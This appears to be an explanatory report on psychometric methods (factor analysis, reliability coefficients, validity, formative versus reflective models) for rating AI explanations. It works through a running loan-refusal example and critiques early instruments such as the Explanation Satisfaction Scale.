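# Psychometric questionnaires for evaluating AI explanations

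## What does psychometrics offer someone who wants to rate AI explanations?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing why an AI system produced a particular output. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. Some XAI methods provide *feature importance*, a list of the inputs that weighed most in the decision. The list might show that low income counted most against the applicant and a short credit history somewhat less. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, compute such weights for a model that is already trained. Other methods provide a *counterfactual*, a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as a specific increase in income. Both explanations can be true of the same refusal, but they give the applicant different information, so a bank choosing between them needs a way to judge which is better.

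Psychometrics is the science of measuring attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or extraversion, usually through questionnaires. It provides methods for writing the questions, working out how many attributes the answers reflect, and checking that a score measures the attribute it is meant to measure. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have used these methods to measure how good people find an explanation.

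Explanations can be compared partly without asking people. A program can compute some metrics, such as *fidelity* (how accurately an explanation reflects what the system actually does), from the model and the explanation alone. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, grant that such metrics work across many systems, but object that they don't account for who receives the explanation. Whether an explanation satisfies someone depends on that person's expertise and earlier experience with AI. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, discuss a loan refusal whose explanation cites the applicant's "income" and "character" as too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean almost anything, so an explanation that reports its weight with perfect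 fidelity still leaves the applicant guessing. Someone has to ask the applicant to find out whether the explanation made sense.

Rossberg and colleagues state that their scale records self-reported understanding, not objective comprehension, and the same holds for any questionnaire of this type. A loan applicant can feel well informed and still be wrong about what would get the loan approved, and only a test of understanding would show the mistake.

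### Why one question is not enough

The easiest way to collect such perceptions is to ask people a single question about how good the explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. In classical test theory, the oldest body of theory in psychometrics, any observed answer $x$ is the sum of a true score $t$ and an error $e$ (Zakariya, 2022, *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*). The error can come from a misread word, a bad mood, or a habit of choosing the middle option. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. The problem with a single question is that a researcher with one answer per person cannot separate the true score from the error.

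When a researcher adds up the answers to several questions, or *items*, the errors peculiar to each item tend to cancel, which makes the total more reliable. If the items measure the same thing equally well and correlate with one another at 0.30, a single item has a reliability of 0.30. Tables in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) give a reliability of 0.72 for six such items and 0.84 for twelve.

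Questionnaires also use several items to cover different qualities of an explanation. One applicant may call an explanation good because it is clear and another because it is complete, and a single rating does not show which. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which XAI researchers use widely, has eight items.

Most items are statements that respondents rate on a scale of agreement. An item is *positively keyed* if agreement counts in favour of the explanation ("I can follow the reasons for the refusal") and *negatively keyed* if agreement counts against it ("The reasons for the refusal confuse me"). Before adding up the answers, the researcher reverses the scores on negatively keyed items, so that 5 becomes 1 on a five-point scale. Using both kinds guards against people who agree with everything and helps to identify careless respondents, such as those who agree with both example statements.

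Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, warn that reversed items confuse some respondents, particularly when they are reversed by adding "not", and distinguish less well between people. Such items can also cluster together because of their wording, so that a statistical analysis finds two attributes where there is one. They advise using reversed items sparingly.

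### The latent variable model

Behind nearly every questionnaire of this kind stands a simple equation. Let $\eta$ be the unobserved attribute, say satisfaction with the explanation, and $x_j$ the answer to item $j$. Then

$$x_j = \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j$$

In words, an answer is a loading times a factor, plus an error. The *factor* $\eta$ is a latent variable, which researchers infer from the answers because they cannot observe it. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the item is linked to the factor. When items and factor are on a standard scale and there is only one factor, the loading is their correlation, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for. That share is 64% for a loading of 0.8 but only 9% for a loading of 0.3, which is why Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) treat items below 0.30 as inadequate in *Best Practices for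 Developing and Validating Scales* and report a common recommendation to keep those at 0.40 or above.

Researchers can test the model against the correlations between items. If two items depend on the same factor and their errors are unrelated, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers can't observe the factor directly, so they infer it from the correlations.

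Working backwards from the answers to an attribute makes sense only if the attribute produces the answers. Stefana and colleagues distinguish a *scale*, whose items are all effects of one underlying attribute, from an *index*, whose items together make up what is being measured and need not correlate. A checklist that records whether the bank's letter names the deciding factor, states the size of the shortfall and gives a contact address would be an index, so factor analysis and the reliability statistics below are the wrong tools for it.

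A rating of an explanation depends on both the person and the explanation, whereas a depression score describes only a person. Rossberg and colleagues therefore planned their sample around differences among the things rated as well as among the people rating them. If a thousand people all rate the same counterfactual, the correlations between items in a factor analysis reflect only differences among people, such as how easily they are pleased. Those data cannot show whether the items also vary together from one explanation to another.

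### From correlations to factors

A hypothetical six-item questionnaire covers the explanation of the refused loan. Items 1 to 3 ask in different ways whether the explanation is clear. Items 4 to 6 ask whether it helps the applicant decide what to do next. The answers correlate at 0.7 within each group of three and at 0.2 between the groups.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
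| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The two clusters are easy to see in this table, but with thirty items and untidy data, researchers need *exploratory factor analysis* (EFA) to find them. They first check that the items correlate enough to be worth analysing, then decide how many factors to keep. They usually base this decision on the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue gives the variance along one dimension, measured in units of a single item's variance. For the table above, the eigenvalues are 3.0, 1.8, and then 0.3 four times. A plot of these values, called a scree plot, drops sharply after the second, which suggests keeping two factors. *Parallel analysis* compares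 the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger, which again leaves two.

Next the researcher applies *rotation*, which turns the factors until each item loads strongly on as few of them as possible. Stefana and colleagues recommend rotations that allow the factors to correlate, since psychological attributes usually do. In the example, every item then has a loading of about 0.84 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at about 0.29. Finally the researcher drops items that load weakly on every factor or load on several at once, and names the remaining factors. The software only groups the items, so the researcher must read them and judge what to call each group, such as "clarity".

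EFA will find some structure in almost any data, including structure peculiar to one sample. Researchers can check that structure with *confirmatory factor analysis* (CFA). They state in advance which items belong to which factor, fix all other loadings at zero, and estimate the rest, preferably from new people's answers. They then measure how far the correlations implied by the fitted model are from the observed ones.

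A chi-square test measures the gap between the model and the data directly, but in a large sample it rejects models for trivial discrepancies. Researchers therefore also report several fit indices, each of which penalises something different.

- The *comparative fit index* (CFI) measures how much better the model does than a baseline in which no items are related. It penalises a model that leaves much of the correlation among the items unexplained. The usual threshold is 0.95 or higher.
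- The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) takes the misfit per degree of freedom, that is, relative to the number of ways in which the model could have failed. It penalises misfit in the population and, for an equal amount of misfit, is harder on the model with more free parameters. The usual threshold is 0.06 or lower.
- The *standardised root mean square residual* (SRMR) is roughly the typical distance between an observed correlation and the predicted one. It penalises wrong predictions as such, with no allowance for how simple the model is. The usual threshold is 0.08 or lower.

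If responses from 300 people had produced exactly the table above, a two-factor CFA would fit perfectly. A CFA with a single "explanation quality" factor would yield a CFI of about 0.55, an RMSEA of about 0.39 and an SRMR of about 0.23, all far from acceptable fit. The single factor would mainly reflect one of the clusters and leave the correlations within the other nearly unexplained.

Real cases are seldom so clear, and people trust the thresholds more than they should. Stefana and colleagues point out that the usual cutoffs come from simulations of specific models with specific faults, and that the fit indices vary with sample size, number of items and strength of loadings. They recommend simulating cutoffs for the model at hand. Good fit also shows only that a structure is compatible with the data, so a factor called "clarity" may still measure something else.

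### Cronbach's alpha and what it leaves open

The most common statistic in questionnaire research is Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability from a single round of answers. For $N$ items with variances $\sigma_j^2$ and a total score with variance $\sigma_X^2$,

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

If the items vary together, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, so the ratio of that sum to the total variance shrinks and alpha rises. *Standardised* alpha, which puts all items on the same scale first, is easier to calculate by hand. It equals the squared number of items times their mean correlation $\bar r$, divided by the sum of all the entries in the correlation table.

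The six loan items have fifteen pairs, six within clusters at 0.7 and nine between clusters at 0.2, so the mean correlation is $(6 \times 0.7 + 9 \times 0.2)/15 = 0.4$. The entries of the table, with ones on the diagonal, add up to 18. Hence

$$\alpha = \frac{N^2\,\bar r}{\text{sum of entries}} = \frac{36 \times 0.4}{18} = 0.80$$

By common convention, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable and 0.80 is good. Yet this questionnaire has an alpha of 0.80 and measures two nearly unrelated things. Alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation, so six items that all correlated at 0.4, with one factor behind them, would also give 0.80. A high alpha therefore does not show that a scale measures one thing.

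Psychometric research had already shown that alpha does not indicate how many factors a test measures. Cortina compared two four-item tests, one with every correlation at 0.30 and the other with two pairs of items correlated at 0.70 and all remaining correlations at 0.10. Both had an alpha of 0.63. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* (Sijtsma, 2009) gives six-item tests with one, two and three clusters that all have an alpha of 0.533. It also gives a series of single-factor tests whose alphas range from 0.90 down to 0.20. Adding items is also an easy way to raise alpha. By Cortina's figures, an alpha of 0.80 requires a mean correlation of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten.

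Suppose the bank's applicants find the feature-importance explanation clear but useless, and the counterfactual useful but hard to follow. The two explanations could get the same average score over six items, and the bank could not detect this difference from an alpha of 0.80.

Even as an estimate of reliability, alpha is exact only if the items measure one factor, load on it equally, and have uncorrelated errors. Unequal loadings make alpha too low. Correlated errors, which two nearly identical items can easily produce, may make it too high; Zakariya gives an example in which alpha is 0.75 but the true reliability is 0.60. Alpha also doesn't measure stability over time (*test-retest reliability*), which requires the same people to answer twice.

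The usual alternative is McDonald's *omega*, which a researcher computes from the loadings after a factor analysis. With one factor, the formula is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

so the loadings may differ from item to item. When loadings are equal and errors unrelated, omega and alpha coincide. Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, agree with Sijtsma that alpha is unsuitable for judging how well a test measures one concept, and prefer a form of omega.

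A researcher who uses omega still has to decide what the score is supposed to mean. *When Cronbach's alpha does (not) indicate the reliability of domain-specific knowledge tests* bases the choice of coefficient on whether one reads a score as a blend of several factors or as mainly one. In the loan example, each answer consists of a part common to all six items, a part common only to its cluster, and error. The total score has a variance of 18, of which 7.2 comes from the part that all six items share, 9 from the two cluster-specific parts, and 1.8 from error. The total therefore has a reliability of 16.2/18, or 0.90, as a blend of clarity and usefulness, but only 7.2/18, or 0.40, as a measure of one general quality. Alpha is 0.80, which does not match the reliability under either reading.

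*Measures of public attitudes towards science*, a review of questionnaires in a neighbouring field, found that alpha was still the most common reliability estimate, often used by default. Stefana and colleagues suggest reporting both alpha, for comparison with older work, and omega, as the better estimate.

### Kinds of validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it measures something consistently, and it has *validity* if that something is what the researcher meant to measure. There are several kinds of evidence for validity.

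*Content validity* is the degree to which the items cover the attribute. Experts on credit and on XAI might find a gap in the questionnaire, such as no item on whether the explanation helps a refused applicant decide what to do next.

*Construct validity* is broader. It is the degree to which all the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended attribute, or *construct*. For example, a satisfaction score for the loan explanation should rise and fall with established measures of satisfaction with explanations.

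A score has *known-groups validity* if it separates cases that ought to differ. For example, applicants who receive the real reasons for their refusal should score the explanation higher than applicants who receive a generic statement such as "your application did not meet our criteria". Boateng and colleagues tested a questionnaire on household water insecurity in Kenya this way and found that, as expected, households with *E. coli* in their drinking water scored higher.

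*Discriminant validity* is evidence that two scores meant to measure different things do so. If satisfaction with the explanation correlates very highly with trust in the bank, the two questionnaires may be measuring the same thing.

XAI papers often use the word "discriminant" for known-groups evidence, because a score that separates good explanations from bad ones "discriminates" between them. Readers who meet the term, as in the abstract of Wijekoon and colleagues, have to check whether the researchers compared two sets of explanations or two measures. The difference matters because a questionnaire that measured only general goodwill would fail a discriminant test but probably pass a known-groups test, since people feel more goodwill after a helpful letter than after an empty one.

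### Building a scale

The guidelines from Boateng and colleagues divide the work into nine steps and those from Stefana and colleagues into eighteen, but the order is much the same.

1. Define the construct. The developers write down what they want to measure, where it stops and which parts they expect it to have, and check that no existing questionnaire already does the job.
2. Write the items. They draw on the literature and on interviews with the kind of people who will answer, and produce two to four times as many items as they mean to keep.
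3. Ask experts to review them. Some three to ten people judge each item for relevance and clarity and point out what is missing.
4. Pilot the draft. Five to fifteen people from the target group think aloud while answering, which reveals items that they read differently from the developers.
5. Run an EFA. A common rule asks for ten respondents per item or 200 to 300 in all. The developers settle the number of factors and discard weak items.
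6. Run a CFA on new data. Boateng and colleagues observe that a number of scales skip this stage and go straight to reliability, although the structure from an EFA is still only a hypothesis.
7. Test reliability and validity. This stage includes the comparisons with known groups and with other measures and, for anyone who wants to compare different populations, a check of measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire works the same way in each.

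Developers often return to earlier steps. If the EFA groups the items in a way that makes no sense under the definition, Stefana and colleagues advise going back to the early steps, because either the items or the definition must be wrong. Researchers who use an existing questionnaire can skip the item writing and the expert panel. According to Boateng and colleagues, validating an existing scale may need only the last four of their nine steps, which are extracting the factors, testing them, and checking reliability and validity.

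## Is explainability one thing or several?

Building a scale starts with defining the construct it measures, and researchers have not agreed on that definition for AI explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report on Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, held in 2025 on the evaluation of XAI, includes a preliminary count by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems across 160 publications. Many of the names overlap or are synonyms, so the number of distinct properties must be smaller.

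*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviews eleven earlier surveys and reports that papers use one name for different measures and different names for the same property. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky et al., 2026) sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. One of its terms is plausibility, a match between the explanation and human expectations, which appears in other lists as coherence, localisation or comprehensibility. A property may also have one name when a program computes it and another when people rate it, as *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge et al., 2023) notes.

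### The twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) compiled the best-known list of properties of good explanations in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed the conceptual literature, merged terms with similar meanings, and arrived at twelve properties in three groups.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
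| Content | Correctness | How truthfully the explanation reflects the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether the explanation answers "why not?" or "what if?" |
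| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex the features in the explanation and their interactions are |
| Presentation | Compactness | How long the explanation is |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it gives probabilities, and how accurate they are |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with what the user already believes |
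| User | Controllability | How far the user can interact with it or correct it |

Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness, also called fidelity, from coherence. Their example is a bad image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct, because the snow did decide the classifier's answer. But people who expect it to highlight the animal would find it incoherent and give it a lower rating for how reasonable it looks. The distinction matters because researchers who measured only one property most often measured coherence.

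Some properties conflict. A more complete explanation covers more of the model, so it is usually longer and therefore less compact. Nauta and colleagues doubt that one method can do well on all twelve properties.

The twelve are *facets*, parts of a construct that researchers can describe separately. They may not match factors, because Nauta and colleagues worked from definitions rather than people's answers. Search engine researchers, by contrast, have tested a list of 26 aspects against people's answers. A refused loan applicant also could not rate all twelve, because the applicant sees only one letter and cannot know whether similar applicants received similar ones.

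### Properties, reactions and effects

Lists of the facets of explainability often mix three kinds of thing. Fidelity and completeness are *properties* of the explanation that don't depend on who reads it. Satisfaction and the feeling of having understood are the user's *reactions*. The *effects* include better decisions and appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

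Existing schemes use similar categories but set the boundaries differently. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues put correctness under "explanation aspects", satisfaction under "user experience", and performance and reliance under "interaction". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, separates measures of the explanation from measures of its effects. Satisfaction is hard to place when there are only two categories, and one scheme covered in the survey groups it with the explanation while another groups it with the user. Treating reactions such as satisfaction as a separate category removes this difficulty.

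Each kind calls for different evidence, and a questionnaire supplies it directly for only one of them.

| Kind | Example | Direct evidence | What a questionnaire records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The letter names the input that decided the refusal | A comparison of the letter with the bank's system | How true or complete the letter seems |
| Reaction | The applicant is satisfied with the letter | The applicant's own answers | The reaction itself |
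| Effect | The applicant makes a change that gets the loan approved | A test, or the applicant's behaviour | What the applicant expects to do or remembers doing |

Completeness is easy to get wrong because the word can describe either a reader's reaction or a property of the explanation. Applicants can report whether a letter explaining a decision told them all they wanted to know, but not whether it named every input the system used, because they have never seen the system. An item such as "the explanation was complete" therefore measures their reaction.

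Measures of the different kinds can also give different results in practice. In a study with 200 participants, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) varied the correctness of explanations and found that self-ratings correlated with tested understanding only when the explanations were fully correct. They also describe an experiment by Kares and colleagues that compared three methods of highlighting the important parts of an image. Which method came out best depended on whether the methods were compared by ratings, tests or computed metrics.

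*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes a hypothesis that would connect the three kinds: good and satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, and that model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing this requires a separate measure for each link, because a score that combined satisfaction and performance could not show which link had failed.

Even the feeling of having understood can be about different things. Speith distinguishes understanding the explanation, understanding the output and understanding the model. Suppose the letter states that the applicant's income was too low. The applicant may understand that sentence, and so the explanation, without understanding the output, which requires seeing why this income led to a refusal. An applicant who understood the model could also predict how the bank's system treats other people. *In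 Terms of Explainability* (2026) further divides understanding the explanation into understanding how information is presented and understanding its content.

Questionnaires can easily fail to separate these objects. Stumpf and colleagues' working definition of perceived understanding covers the model, its outputs and the explanations. Yet one item they quote from earlier studies, "I can predict how the model will behave", concerns only the model. An applicant could reasonably disagree with it even after reading a perfectly clear letter.

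### Reflective and formative measurement

Suppose a researcher has decided to measure reactions only. Several facets remain, and there are two accounts of how they relate to the construct. In *reflective* measurement the construct causes the answers, as in the latent variable model behind a scale. In *formative* measurement the facets together make up the construct, as in an index. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, gives an equation for the formative model that amounts to

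$$\eta = \sum_j w_j x_j + \zeta$$

Here $\eta$ is the construct, $x_j$ is the score on facet $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that facet, and $\zeta$ is whatever the facets don't capture. This error applies to the construct as a whole rather than to each answer. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) recommends choosing between the models by checking the direction of causation, whether the items are interchangeable, and whether they vary together.

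A letter that is clear but incomplete tests both models. It says in one plain sentence that the applicant's income was too low, but omits the short credit history that also counted. The applicant senses that something is missing, and rates the letter one standard deviation above average for clarity and one below for completeness.

Under a reflective model with a loading of 0.8 for each item, the best estimate of the factor is exactly average, because the high rating and the low one are both errors and cancel out. The model also implies that the two items correlate at 0.64, so if answers follow a normal distribution, a gap of two standard deviations or more should occur in only about 2% of cases. A bank that sends out many short letters would see such gaps far more often.

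A formative model treats both ratings as information. With equal weights, the letter again scores average. With a weight of 0.7 on clarity and 0.3 on completeness, it scores 0.4 above average, and with the weights reversed, 0.4 below. The right weights cannot be determined from the ratings of the two facets, so someone has to choose them or estimate them from an outside measure, such as applicants' overall satisfaction.

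The formative model suits this case better. If the bank added the missing reason, completeness would rise but clarity might not, so the two do not share a single cause. The items are also not interchangeable, because the letter would score as excellent on a questionnaire without the completeness item.

Not every explanation questionnaire is formative. VanderWeele points out that researchers can measure life satisfaction with several similar statements about life as a whole, which looks like a scale, or with questions about work, family and health, which looks like an index. Researchers have the same choice when measuring explanations. Answers to "I am satisfied with this letter" and "this letter is good enough for me" plausibly share one cause, while "this letter is clear" and "this letter is complete" describe separate components.

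The two models can also work at different levels. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) discusses software quality, whose dimensions may be only weakly correlated. Accuracy, efficiency and usability can each have reflective items, and the three dimensions together form quality. An explanation questionnaire could likewise have several reflective items on clarity and several on completeness, and combine the two scores formatively.

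### What this means for factor analysis and alpha

In a formative construct, a facet may be very important without correlating with the others. A researcher who drops items because they load weakly in a factor analysis may therefore drop part of the construct.

The correlation between two facets also depends on what varies in the sample. Among people who all rate one letter, clarity and completeness will correlate positively, because some people are easier to please than others. If people rate many letters of different lengths, the longer ones may score higher on completeness and lower on clarity, which may make the correlation negative. If it is −0.3, standardised alpha for the two items is −0.86, which makes no sense as a reliability, even though applicants may care about both facets.

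Raising alpha can also make a questionnaire worse. If five clarity items correlate at 0.6 with one another and a completeness item correlates at 0.1 with each of them, alpha for all six is 0.82. Dropping the completeness item raises alpha to 0.88, but the questionnaire then measures only clarity. For a formative construct, researchers have to use content validity to decide which facets to keep.

VanderWeele also argues that a good fit for one factor doesn't establish that a single underlying variable causes the answers. Four of the five items in the Satisfaction with Life Scale are associated with mortality, but there is effectively no evidence of an association for the fifth, which would be odd if all five reflected a single cause. VanderWeele considers both models too simple, because the reality behind the answers nearly always has several dimensions.

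Even so, VanderWeele allows researchers to average the items when the scale is the outcome of a study, provided they value the items equally. Most comparisons of explanations use ratings as outcomes. But whether the items deserve equal weight is a value judgement, and researchers cannot confirm statistically that clarity and completeness matter equally to a refused applicant.

### One total or a profile of scores

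A single total score lets a bank that must choose one XAI method rank the candidates, and it is easy to report and compare. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) went further and proposed estimating a single "degree of explainability" for a system. Even that proposal treats truthfulness separately, because highly correct information can explain poorly.

When ratings of different properties are combined into a total, the ranking of explanations may depend on the weights. Suppose applicants give a short letter 4.6 for clarity and 2.2 for completeness, and a long letter 3.0 and 3.6. With equal weights, the short letter scores higher, 3.4 to 3.3. If completeness counts for 60%, the long letter scores higher, 3.36 to 3.16. With computed metrics, rankings can shift widely even within one property. In a table in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), the same explanation method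 ranks second on one measure of faithfulness and sixteenth on another. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) considers a single prescriptive formula for evaluating XAI unlikely.

A profile reports each facet separately and is mainly useful for finding faults. The bank could see from the scores above that it should add the missing reasons to the short letter and simplify the long one. The totals of 3.4 and 3.3 would hide these faults, because they make the two letters look about equally good. Nauta and colleagues recommend a profile for this reason, perhaps shown as a radar chart or a set of labels like those on consumer goods.

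VanderWeele gives an example from medicine in which a total score obscured which component was associated with the outcome. Chang and colleagues followed 76,362 nurses and found that those in the top quarter of a social integration index developed coronary heart disease at a rate about a fifth lower than those in the bottom quarter. The index combined religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage. When the researchers examined these separately, only frequent religious attendance was associated with the disease. Similarly, a total score on an explanation questionnaire might predict suitable reliance when only one facet was responsible.

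The scores in a profile are less reliable than a total score because each comes from fewer items, and the differences between them are less reliable still. If clarity and completeness each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.60, the difference between them has a reliability of only $(0.80 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.50$. The more closely the scores correlate, the less the profile adds. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used six constructs of explanation quality that were internally reliable but highly correlated. The researchers kept them separate on conceptual grounds and advised readers to treat differences between them as provisional. *Teaching Software Metrology* would combine subscales that correlate so highly.

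The bank also cannot choose between the letters from a profile alone when each is better on one facet. It could set a minimum for each facet and rank only the explanations that pass. With a minimum of 3 for both facets, the short letter fails on completeness, however clear it is. Nauta and colleagues also want minimum standards for XAI methods, and accept any trade-off between properties if those who make it give sufficient reasons.

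## How were the first explanation questionnaires made and tested?

Many items in today's explanation questionnaires come from *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2018 paper by Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper introduced two short instruments, one for researchers and one for users. In 2020 another group adapted a well-known usability questionnaire to explanations. Little evidence supported these instruments when they appeared. Hoffman's group had tried its user scale on eight people, and the 2020 group had tried its questionnaire on one doctor.

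### Similar questions for researchers and users

The *Explanation Goodness Checklist* is for researchers, who read an explanation and answer yes or no to seven statements about it. Hoffman and colleagues want them to be independent of the XAI system's builders, because the checklist is meant to test the builders' belief that their explanations are good.

Users complete the *Explanation Satisfaction Scale* after they have worked with the system and received at least one explanation. They rate eight statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system. They separate it from goodness because a well-made explanation may not satisfy a particular user, depending on what they already know and want to do.

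Both instruments are based on attributes from the psychological literature: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Typical items in the user scale are "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" and "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete". The researcher fills in the name of the system.

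The checklist has nearly the same items as the user scale, with small differences in wording. Its completeness item asks whether the explanation *is* sufficiently complete, while the user scale asks whether it *seems* complete. This fits the distinction between a property of the explanation and a reaction to it. But the checklist also asks whether the explanation is satisfying, and a judge who ticks "yes" is reporting a reaction too.

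Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, argue that the checklist's yes-or-no answers cannot capture small differences between two designs. They add that the two instruments are hard to compare, since only the user scale covers whether the explanation is useful for the user's goals. A bank could not simply compare its colleagues' checklist answers with its applicants' ratings to find out where the two groups disagree. The tests in the 2018 paper cover only the user scale, and XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page in an online toolkit for XAI researchers, acknowledges that data on the checklist's reliability are still lacking.

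Most items in the user scale are also about how the system works in general, whereas a refusal letter explains one decision. People may not take the items' general wording literally. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems*, 80 participants rated a diagnostic AI system for attributes such as satisfaction, sufficiency and completeness. Those who received explanations of individual cases gave higher ratings, but a general explanation of the AI at the start made no difference compared with a control group. The researchers concluded that satisfaction ratings reflect the immediate situation, so a high score on these attributes may reveal little about whether people understand the system as a whole.

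### Choosing items by expert vote

Hoffman and colleagues chose the items for the user scale with the *content validity ratio* (CVR), which Lawshe introduced in 1975. Each member of a panel marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If $n_e$ of the $N$ experts mark it as essential, then

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The CVR is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose a questionnaire on credit refusal letters has an item asking whether the letter helps the applicant decide what to do next, and 12 of 15 credit experts call it essential. The CVR is $(12 - 7.5)/7.5 = 0.60$. With 11 votes it would be 0.47.

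The usual minimum for a panel of 15 is 0.49, so the item needs at least 12 votes to pass. The minimum guards against agreement by chance. If all 15 experts decided by tossing a coin, the item would get 12 or more votes about 2% of the time, and 11 or more about 6% of the time.

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting of XAI researchers to judge nine draft items. Fifteen described themselves as computer scientists and three as psychologists. Lawshe's rule counts only votes for "essential", but Hoffman and colleagues also counted votes for "useful", which makes it much easier for an item to pass. If 16 of the 35 had called an item essential, 12 useful and 7 unnecessary, its CVR would be −0.09 under Lawshe's rule and 0.60 under theirs.

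Agreement was moderate even with the easier rule. The average CVR was 0.60 among the computer scientists and 0.43 among panellists with doctorates. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the critical value and consider the agreement reasonably high for such a large panel. If they rescaled the votes as Lawshe did, an average of 0.43 means more than a quarter of the votes were "not necessary".

They dropped one item, which stated that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", because many panellists found it confusing. It was the only negatively keyed item, so agreeing with any of the remaining eight raises the explanation's score. An applicant who strongly agrees with all eight gives the bank's letter the maximum score of 40, even if they haven't read it.

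Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71, which are hard to reconcile, and they don't state whose answers they used. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.71 would have a standardised alpha of 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.43. Later data do confirm that the items vary together. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* used the eight-item scale and found an alpha of 0.91. However, a scale with a high alpha can still measure more than one factor, as the loan questionnaire with two clusters showed.

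### The test with eight volunteers

Hoffman and colleagues next checked whether good explanations score higher than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at their institute rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes, and how mobile phones find directions. A small group of experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The good text on phones describes how satellites locate the phone and how a map service then calculates a route from distance and traffic. The bad text begins with the claim that phones give good directions because they "have really accurate maps on them".

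The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap was large, about one and a half standard deviations, but with so few volunteers it was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p < .08). Ratings of the bad explanations also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 11.46 against 3.40 for the good ones, possibly because some of the bad texts read quite well. For example, someone who knows no meteorology could easily be satisfied with the bad hurricane explanation, that the computer looks up earlier hurricanes that started in the same place and picks the path most of them took.

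The paper reports a mean score of 42.75, but eight items with a maximum of 5 points each can total only 40, so the volunteers may have answered all nine draft items. The paper also gives an F statistic of 0.455, which would mean a p-value of about 0.5. The decimal point is probably misplaced, because an F of 4.55 would fit the reported p-value.

Hoffman and colleagues call this result discriminant validity and conclude that the scale is valid. In this report's terms, it is rather weak known-groups evidence. The bad texts were worse in several ways at once, so almost any measure of general approval would have shown a gap. The volunteers also rated short texts about familiar technology, although the scale is intended for people who have just worked with an AI system.

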